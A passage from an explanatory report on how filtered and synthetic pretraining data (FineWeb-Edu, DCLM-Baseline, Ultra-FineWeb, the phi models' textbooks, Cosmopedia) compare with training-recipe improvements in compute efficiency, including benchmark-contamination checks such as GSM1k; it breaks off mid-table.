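The filter's effect looks larger when measured in tokens saved. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues describe this as an almost tenfold saving over Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, which needed about 300 billion. The model trained on ordinary FineWeb ended at about 33% after 350 billion tokens, so the educational filter alone cut the tokens needed about ninefold. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining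 Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) put the saving from such filters at up to tenfold.

That figure is sensitive to small errors because MMLU scores rise slowly with more training. The FineWeb-Edu model gained only about 3.4 points between 38 and 350 billion tokens. If its score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, each extra point required nearly doubling the tokens. An error of one point in either model's score would therefore change the estimated saving by a factor of almost two.

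The saving also depends on the test, and on some texts it becomes a loss. Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of both models on many kinds of text (lower is better):

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia, general sample | 8.7 | 8.6 |
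| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The filtered corpus made the model better at predicting research papers and worse at predicting forum posts, which is the kind of reversal that Millidge suspected. The Wikipedia results also bear on the trends that Ho and colleagues measured with loss on old text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting WikiText, the Wikipedia sample that Ho and colleagues used, but the model trained on ordinary FineWeb was slightly better on a second, general sample of Wikipedia. A trend measured on text like the second sample might therefore barely reflect a filter that adds 11 points on ARC.

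### DataComp-LM

Li and colleagues' competition is a series of data ablations on their pool of web text. Participants select text from the pool, train a model with a prescribed recipe and test it on 53 tasks. The contest comes in five sizes, from a model with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. The largest takes about 600 times as much computation as the smallest. Every size provides about 57 pool tokens for each training token, so participants can filter very strictly before they run out of text and have to repeat it.

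The organisers ran 416 experiments to build a strong entry, the DCLM-Baseline corpus. Their main measure is the Core score, an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

As with FineWeb, more careful text extraction improved results, raising the Core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to about 24. The choice between two methods of removing duplicates changed the score by no more than 0.2 points.

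The team then compared seven ways of selecting pages by quality, again with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Selection method | Core score |
|---|---|
| None beyond simple rules and removal of duplicates | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on a numerical summary of the page | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
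| Pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Pages on which a small model is most confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did slightly worse than no selection. The best performer, fastText, is also one of the simplest. It uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words on a page, and it learns from examples of good and ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of which were random web pages that served as the ordinary text.

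The choice of good examples mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Earlier developers had used Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, these examples gave a Core score of 41.0. A mixture like the one used for GPT-3's filter gave 37.5, Wikipedia alone gave 35.7 and the Reddit-linked pages gave 34.7. The new examples look more like benchmark questions and answers than encyclopedia articles do, which may explain part of their advantage.

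Strictness helped too. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave 41.0, keeping 15% gave 39.8 and keeping 20% gave 38.7.

Replacing a third of the web text with well-regarded sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange) raised the Core score by 2.2 points for C4, an older and more loosely filtered corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. Human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing training text.

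To check for leaked answers, Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description. The model's scores on both tests rose slightly, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains.

They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu with their own recipe:

| Corpus | Training tokens | Core score | MMLU |
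|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

The model did better on both measures when trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline than on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu is itself strictly filtered. For this model and these tests, using DCLM-Baseline therefore saved more than half the tokens.

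This comparison measures the effect of changing the whole corpus rather than just the classifier, because the two corpora also differ in text extraction and deduplication. Sabolčec and colleagues came closer to comparing classifiers alone. They adapted both classifiers to more than 100 languages, applied them to the same pool and kept the top 10% each time. Billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens in 21 languages then scored about the same with either classifier. Models trained on the educational classifier's selections averaged 41.1% or 41.4%, depending on a technical choice, and those trained on the DCLM classifier's averaged 41.5% or 40.9%. This evidence is limited because the models were small and the classifiers were adapted copies, but it suggests that steps other than the classifier produced a good part of DCLM-Baseline's lead.

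### Comparisons with other groups' models

The best-known result from DataComp-LM is a comparison of its final model with other models, not an ablation. Li and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% with 6.6 times as much computation. On the Core score, the two were nearly equal, at 57.1 and 57.6 respectively. The DataComp-LM model used 40% less computation than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with a public corpus, which scored 57.1% on MMLU.

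Much besides data quality differed between the two models, so the 6.6 can't be read as the value of better data alone. Li and colleagues added collections of code and mathematics to their web text. Near the end of training they switched to a mixture with 30% mathematics and a stricter web filter, and they averaged the parameters of two versions of the model. These choices include changes to both the data and the training recipe. Meta has not published Llama 3's corpus, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse its text was, if it was worse at all.

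Llama 3 8B is also an awkward baseline because Meta trained it on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, against about 380 for the DataComp model. Each extra token helps less as training goes on, so a model that stops earlier will look more efficient than one that trains longer, even if both use the same text.

The comparison with Llama 2 has the same weakness. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 7B on MMLU by 5 points with a seventh of the computation, but Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

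*MiniCPM4* (2025) makes a similar claim about a model trained on a newer filtered corpus, Ultra-FineWeb. The 8-billion-parameter model reportedly performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 22% of the training tokens. The MiniCPM team also changed the attention mechanism, the training objective and the method for choosing settings, and generated large amounts of synthetic text for mathematics and coding. The 22% figure fairly describes the combined effect of these changes, but we can't infer the filter's contribution from it.

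### Sixty-three tokens sifted for each one kept

DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. Its makers therefore sifted about 63 tokens for each one they kept.

Much of the discarded text was not bad writing. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), whose *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues that filters lose their advantage when computation is plentiful, ran the same steps on a random sample of the pool and recorded how much survived:

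| Step | Share of the pool left | Reduction at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only English | 28.2% | 3.5× |
| Apply the remaining simple rules | 13% | 2.2× |
| Remove duplicates and apply the fastText classifier | 2.1% | 6.2× |

On a logarithmic scale, removing non-English text accounts for about a third of the filtering. If English makes up the same share of the whole pool, the pool contains about 68 trillion English tokens, and the ratio within English is about 18 to 1. The three reductions multiply to 48 rather than 63, perhaps because a small random sample contains fewer duplicate pages than the full pool.

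A filter can reduce the number of tokens a model trains on without reducing the amount of source text required. The FineWeb-Edu model needed 38 billion tokens to match a model trained on 350 billion tokens of ordinary FineWeb. But the filter keeps only about one FineWeb token in 11.5, so producing those 38 billion took about 440 billion tokens of FineWeb, more than the ordinary run used. The filtered run still saved computation, which is valuable to a developer with plenty of web text but limited computing power. A developer with only 350 billion tokens of FineWeb would have about 30 billion left after filtering, and would have to repeat some of them to reach 38 billion.

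The final DataComp model was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, most of them from DCLM-Baseline. At 63 raw tokens for each token kept, producing a corpus of that size would take more than 160 trillion tokens of web text. The same calculation for Llama 3 would require Meta's filtering ratio, which is not public.

A high ratio isn't necessarily a sign of a good filter. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes bad lines from a page where older pipelines would drop the whole page. It kept more tokens than the rule-based filters of FineWeb and DataComp-LM, and the resulting models scored higher. The extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement, since a version that selected pages only by web address and language kept about 70% more tokens than either older pipeline and did worse than both throughout training.

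### Choosing the examples by experiment

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline teams used judgement to decide what good text looks like, then trained models to test that judgement. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested candidate examples on a language model, then trained their classifier only on those that had improved the model.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, too many to repeat for every candidate dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore took a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, with the candidate data making up 30% of the mixture. This takes about 110 H100 hours. It measures how much the data helps a nearly finished model, which may differ from how much it helps from the start of training, but the results broadly agreed with those of full training runs in a comparison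 of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu.

The examples that passed included highly graded web pages, instructions with answers, textbooks and machine-written educational text. Wang and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 documents, half of them good examples, and applied it to FineWeb. It kept about 1 trillion English tokens, or one in 15. The classifier also needs far less compute than FineWeb-Edu's, processing 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs, compared with 6,000 hours on H100s.

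The Ultra-FineWeb paper compares 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu or Ultra-FineWeb. The model trained on Ultra-FineWeb did best overall. Since all three corpora come from the same source, this is a cleaner comparison of filters than the one between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped only in the first round, and later rounds sometimes made the language model worse. It consistently helped to keep only the pages that several classifiers agreed on.

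### Which benchmarks improve

An average score can hide the fact that a filter helps a great deal on one benchmark and does nothing on the others. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for each benchmark. The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, with and without filters.

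One filter was the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The other, their own, sorts pages into a tree of groups with similar content. A large model grades up to 100 sample passages from a group. The algorithm keeps the whole group if the average grade is clearly high, drops it if the average is clearly low, and otherwise moves on to the smaller groups within it. The large model grades less than 10% of the text.

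The team tested the filters on three corpora, but two of them left little room for filtering. C4 has only 173 billion tokens, so a filter could remove almost nothing from it without making the model reread text, and The Pile has 334 billion. The version of FineWeb they used has 4.13 trillion. On FineWeb, the 4-billion-parameter model got these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | No filter | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Tree filter, general quality |
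|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 37.9 | 48.5 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 22.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.4 | 26.0 | 25.7 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 48.8 | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 43.1 | 42.7 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 71.1 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 63.1 | 60.6 | 63.5 |

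The educational classifier improved ARC by more than 10 points, but it made little difference to scores on the common-sense tests or lowered them. The tree filter, whose grader scored text for clear writing and useful information of any kind, improved ARC by less but did not lower scores on the other tests. The MMLU and OpenBookQA rows are hard to interpret because guessing gives 25% on both and none of the models did much better.

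In *DataDecide*, the largest set of data ablations so far, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the best measure of how much of this could be chance. They trained models of 14 sizes, up to a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, on each of 25 corpora, including versions of C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. They ran every combination with three random seeds, but stopped most of the repeats early. For some corpora, the scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

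With that much noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The gain on ARC is far larger than that, but the 2.5-point loss on WinoGrande could be noise, and the same filter raised WinoGrande by 2.4 points in the 1-billion-parameter model. Other small differences between filters may also be noise. When Penedo and colleagues chose among 16 simple rules for FineWeb, the average scores all lay between 42.0% and 42.9%, though averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise.

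The drop on HellaSwag is more credible because it appears elsewhere. Penedo and colleagues set their threshold at 3 points partly to protect performance on HellaSwag and similar tests. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beats FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion training tokens, but that FineWeb is ahead after 380 billion and also leads on PIQA and WinoGrande.

Such reversals limit how well small ablations can predict results at larger scales. Li and colleagues found that rankings of ten curation methods at smaller scales correlated closely with the ranking at 7 billion parameters (0.84 to 0.98). Magnusson and colleagues set a harder test, using small models to predict which of any two of their 25 corpora would be better for a billion-parameter model. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time. Some of the errors were due to noise, but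 the performance curves of different corpora also crossed frequently as the models grew.

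## Textbook-style training data and the phi models

In 2023, a team at Microsoft Research went beyond filtering existing pages and had a language model write part of the training corpus in the style of a textbook. The resulting small model, phi-1, beat much larger ones on a standard programming test. Epoch AI cites the phi series as an example of how synthetic (machine-written) text can cut the computation needed for a given performance.

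### The three datasets behind phi-1

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that most public code teaches programming badly. Many files depend on other files, contain little except settings, or bury the interesting logic in poorly documented functions. They assembled three datasets that they hoped would teach it better:

| Dataset | Tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
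| Filtered code | about 6 billion | Public Python files and Stack Overflow pages |
| Textbooks | under 1 billion | GPT-3.5 |
| Exercises with solutions | about 180 million | GPT-3.5 |

The team filtered the code with much the same method later used on web pages for FineWeb-Edu. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples by their educational value for a student learning basic coding, and a small classifier trained on those grades cut the code from more than 35 billion tokens to about 6 billion.

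GPT-3.5 tends to repeat the same ideas when asked for a textbook, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader. One sample lesson defines singular matrices, then gives a short Python function that tests for them. Each of the roughly 880,000 exercises describes a Python function and gives its code.

The model has 1.3 billion parameters. The team first trained it on the filtered code and the textbooks for about eight passes, or a little over 50 billion tokens, which took less than four days on eight graphics processors. They called this version phi-1-base. They then trained it on the exercises for another seven hours, or up to 17 passes based on their reported settings, and called the result phi-1.

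### Where the HumanEval score came from

HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems. Each describes a Python function, and the model has to write code that passes a set of tests. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems on its first attempt.

The team also trained a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, on successive versions of the data:

| Training data | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
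| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | 29 |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 33 |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% | about 74 |

Filtering clearly helped. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2% after about 200 billion tokens, while the one trained on filtered code reached 17.7% after about 75 billion. We can't calculate how many tokens filtering saved in reaching 17.7%, because the model trained on unfiltered code never reached that score.

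The textbooks raised the number of problems solved by only four, which could easily be chance. The exercises raised it by about 41, or three-quarters of the total gain. They mattered as much in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 29% to 50.6%.

The exercises have the same format as HumanEval, so they may have prepared the model for that test more than they taught it to program. After training on them, phi-1 also got better at using Pygame and Tkinter, two code libraries that the exercises don't contain. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model organise what it had learned earlier, though their evidence is a handful of chosen examples.

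### The comparison with larger models

StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on HumanEval after training on 1 trillion tokens. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1 as 10 times smaller than competing models, with a dataset 100 times smaller. They count each distinct token once in the dataset comparison, but phi-1 trained on its data about eight times. Counting repeats, StarCoder trained on only about 20 times as many tokens as phi-1 and, by the formula C = 6ND, used about 240 times as much computation.

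Much of phi-1's lead came from the exercises, since phi-1-base scored lower than StarCoder. Other developers had trained StarCoder further on machine-written programming tasks, and the resulting model, WizardCoder, scored 57.3%. This kind of extra training added about 24 points to StarCoder's score and 22 to phi-1-base's.

The models also differ in what they can do. StarCoder learned many programming languages, while phi-1 learned only Python. Phi-1 is weak on less common code libraries, and it performs worse when a request contains grammatical mistakes. In one example, it correctly wrote a neural network with three layers but failed when asked for four. HumanEval hardly tests these abilities, so the tokens StarCoder used to learn them appear wasted when the models are compared on that benchmark.

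A better comparison is with CodeGen, an older family of code models from which phi-1 took its architecture and tokenizer. The largest CodeGen model has 16.1 billion parameters, was trained on 577 billion tokens and scored 29.3%, almost the same as phi-1-base. Its training took about 140 times as much computation, and the exercises can't explain that difference. But the two teams chose different training settings, and neither trained a model on the other's data.

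All these counts also leave out the text used to train GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could write a correct lesson on singular matrices because OpenAI had trained it on a far larger corpus, including material on linear algebra and Python. A lesson of a few hundred tokens can therefore give phi-1 a selected, condensed part of the information in a great many pages that were never in its own training data. The filter also brought in outside information, through GPT-4's grades and through a CodeGen model that turned each sample into numbers for the classifier. Phi-1's 7 billion tokens are a fair count of the distinct text it was trained on, but they understate the amount of text its abilities depend on. How much of that earlier text to count toward phi-1's total is an open question.

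### Removing the exercises that resembled the test

Critics could charge that Microsoft had used the exercises to fit phi-1 to HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues anticipated this and first ran the usual check, searching for 13-word sequences that appear in both the exercises and the test. They found four matches, all coincidental.

This check is weak because rewording a question defeats it. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test questions. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, about as well as GPT-4, and the standard checks did not flag its training data.

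Gunasekar and colleagues therefore also looked for exercises that resembled test problems in meaning or in the structure of the code. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the two closest numbers in a list, and one exercise asks for the two closest holes on a line. The code is nearly identical. The team removed such exercises, retrained phi-1 on the rest and compared it with StarCoder, which had the help of a special prompt:

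| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light pruning (42,500 exercises removed)** | | | | |
| With a close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| **Heavy pruning (354,000 exercises removed)** | | | | |
| With a close match in the exercises | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
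| Without one | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

When trained without 40% of the exercises, phi-1 solved only nine fewer problems and still outscored StarCoder. This is good evidence against the claim that it had simply memorised answers.

The retraining result is a weaker reply to the charge that the exercises prepared phi-1 for this particular kind of test. The retrained model still had more than 500,000 exercises in HumanEval's format. On problems without a close match in the exercises, phi-1 and StarCoder did about equally well, so nearly all of phi-1's lead came from problems like those in its exercises. Phi-1-base's score of 29% is a better guide to what the model could do without the exercises.

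A separate team without access to the exercises also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 got 52%, StarCoder 51% and phi-1-base 37%. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but its lead was only one point, down from 17 on HumanEval. The result is still impressive, because StarCoder is 12 times larger.

### From programming to general knowledge

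Microsoft next applied the method to common sense and general knowledge with phi-1.5. According to a Weights & Biases blog post named after the first paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Microsoft trained the model on phi-1's 7 billion tokens and about 20 billion new synthetic tokens generated from 20,000 topics. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 performed about as well as Llama 2 7B on nearly all benchmarks.

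The same report describes a version trained only on filtered web text. This version outperformed Falcon-RW-1.3B and every other existing model of its size, though it used only 15% of the web dataset that Falcon-RW-1.3B was trained on. So careful filtering was enough to beat similar models without any synthetic textbooks. A version trained on both synthetic and web text did better on reasoning tasks than the one trained without web text.

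Phi-2 followed, with 2.7 billion parameters. It scored 56.7% on MMLU, compared with 54.8% for Llama 2 13B and 60.1% for Mistral 7B, according to *Small but Significant* (2025).

Critics continued to suspect that the phi models had been fitted to tests. They posted examples in which phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems laid out as in a well-known benchmark but failed when the layout changed slightly, and took this as a sign that it had memorised the test.

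### GSM1k

The best outside evidence on this charge comes from a new version of GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, all written by people without help from language models. A model should do equally well on both sets if it has learned school mathematics, but worse on GSM1k if it has partly memorised GSM8k.

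This works only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched them by the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

The last column below gives the gap with a different prompt, whose worked examples don't come from GSM8k:

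| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 mini, short context | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 mini, long context | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 medium, short context | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3 medium, long context | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
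| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |

All six phi models did worse on the new problems with the standard prompt, by an average of 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues name phi and Mistral as the families that show this pattern most systematically. With the other prompt, the average gap for the phi models shrinks to 2.3 points. The gaps for individual models are less certain, with standard errors of one to two points.

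These gaps are too small to explain the phi models' apparent efficiency. On problems phi-2 can't have seen, it scored 50.4%, Llama 2 13B scored 24.6%, and Llama 2 70B, which has about 26 times as many parameters as phi-2, scored 54.4%.

However, GSM1k can only detect fitting to particular questions. Its problems closely imitate GSM8k's, so a model trained on thousands of similar exercises would have an advantage on both. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that leaked questions explain all the gaps. Models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probability to GSM8k's text, as they would if they had been trained on it, but there were clear exceptions. Developers could also produce a gap by collecting data similar to the benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

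### Cosmopedia and other open textbooks

Microsoft kept some details of how it generated the phi data secret, so other groups had to devise their own methods. The best-known open attempt is Cosmopedia, from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, generated the dataset's 25 billion tokens using more than 10,000 hours of H100 graphics processor time. The dataset has over 30 million texts, including textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, according to IndiaAI's *Cosmopedia redefining the synthetic data landscape with the largest open dataset*. As with phi-1, avoiding repetition was a central concern, and Hugging Face recommends varying the source material, format and intended reader.

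In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared Cosmopedia with web text under a single recipe. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens from each corpus and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Corpus | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 13.8 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 13.0 |
| FineWeb pages with high educational grades | 11.8 |
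| Cosmopedia | 10.3 |
| FineWeb pages with low educational grades | 8.8 |

Training on Cosmopedia gave better results than training on the worst web pages, but worse results than training on any of the three filtered corpora. A textbook style is therefore not enough to match filtered data. This doesn't refute Microsoft's results, which came from text generated with different prompts and by a different model.

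Researchers at Meta reached a similar conclusion by measuring loss. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on synthetic textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained on unfiltered web pages. Mixing one-third textbooks with web text did better than web text alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone. In small training runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

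Textbook-style corpora did badly by both measures when used on their own, although loss on a broad range of text is a hard test for a corpus written in one style, and Kang and colleagues wrote their textbooks with a fairly small model, Mistral 7B.

### Textbook-style data in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work has moved from having models write textbooks from scratch to having them rewrite existing pages. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, points out that text a large model writes from scratch is expensive and inherits that model's peculiarities. When a model rewrites a page, more of the content comes from the page.

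This approach has done better in controlled comparisons. Kang and colleagues found that in large training runs, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone.

Niklaus and colleagues tested four teaching formats. Their model scored 11.8 when trained only on highly graded FineWeb pages, and 14.3 when tutorials rewritten from such pages replaced half of the training tokens. It scored 14.5 with lists of questions and answers, 14.8 with tables and 15.3 with mathematics problems.

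The rewriting model doesn't need to be large. Mathematics problems written by the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced a slightly better model than those written by the 27-billion-parameter version. Variety in the texts mattered more than how closely they followed the prompt. Qwen 3 followed instructions more reliably than a small model called SmolLM2, but about three-quarters of its texts opened with the same word, and models trained on them did worse than those trained on SmolLM2's texts.

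Web text remains necessary, since for all four formats a half-and-half mixture of rewritten text and web pages beat rewritten text alone. Even the mixtures scored below DCLM-Baseline on HellaSwag, which tests plausible endings, and PIQA, which tests everyday physics. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also cautions that good synthetic text is hard to produce, and that its benefits are harder to get with larger models and longer training.

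Textbooks written from scratch are still used, mostly alongside other kinds of training data. According to Kang and colleagues, the makers of phi-4 argue that such data improves reasoning in large training runs, where more web text brings diminishing returns. They also acknowledge that it weakens a model's factual grounding and may lead it to make up more false information. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that organising synthetic textbooks as whole books makes them more useful for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning.

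As with phi-1's exercises, text in the new formats may raise scores because it resembles the benchmark rather than because it is generally better. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Their table format, which ends with a question and its answer, improved scores by almost 19 points on a reading test made of questions and answers. They checked for leaked test questions and found fewer matches in the rewritten text than in the original web pages. But they searched for shared runs of words, which rewriting a page removes even if it keeps the question.

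## Experiments that separate the recipe from the data

To measure how much historical progress came from recipes and how much from text, researchers need to train models with old recipes on new corpora and with new recipes on old ones, as Millidge and the applicants on Manifund proposed. The applicants also wanted to use one recipe to train models on a corpus from each year between 2014 and 2026. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a small-scale experiment that does much of this.

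### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Patel and Han picked one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe is GPT-2's, and the latest is from OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The later recipes have better optimizers and learning-rate schedules, new ways of encoding word order, and more carefully chosen initial weights. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the latest is Ultra-FineWeb.

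They trained all 49 combinations with a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, using one random seed for each. To measure how performance grows with computation, they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and at least three seeds. If the best ratio was near 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget was enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains more text than that, so its small size probably did not put it at a disadvantage here, though it would be a serious handicap for a modern model.

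Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same batch size and passages of 2,048 tokens. For each combination and budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus.

They also tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, because a rate that suits one recipe can make another perform worse. They tested several rates at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the settings that Ai2 had published for small models. They tuned the other settings less thoroughly, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. The limited tuning probably favoured OLMo-2, if any recipe, because its developers had already tuned it at this scale.

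Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They calculated a compute multiplier by dividing the compute used with a reference corpus or recipe by the least compute with which the newer one reached the same score. A corpus that needs 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the reference's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP has a multiplier of 12.

### Twelvefold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes

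These are the gains from 2019 to 2025:

| What changed | Total gain | Gain per year | Interval for the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The factor of 15 is the yearly rate of 1.57 compounded over six years. The intervals extend one standard deviation each way, so a true rate has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside its interval.

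Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. That ratio overstates the difference. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the product of the two gains and recipes for 34%.

Neither the recipes nor the data improved steadily. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's makers aimed for variety more than strict filtering, combining 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, program code and parliamentary debates. Little of this helps a model answer easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test on patents or code might well have reversed the order, so the data multiplier partly measures how well each corpus suits OLMES. Patel and Han also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs, where its greater size would matter.

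The GPT-NeoX recipe scored higher on the benchmarks than the GPT-2 recipe at the four smaller budgets but lower at 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, NeoX had a lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that noise in the benchmark scores caused the reversal. The multipliers for NeoX and the Pile are less certain than the others because Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get them.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply to the joint gain

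If the gains from data and recipes were independent, changing both would multiply efficiency by 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain is only about 15×. If the errors are independent, the two figures differ by about 2.4 standard deviations, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the gains are mostly independent. They fitted the scores of the 49 combinations as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect, which explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise.

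An additive formula can fit that well even when the gains interact strongly. Consider four invented scores:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 40 | 44 |
| New corpus | 48 | 48 |

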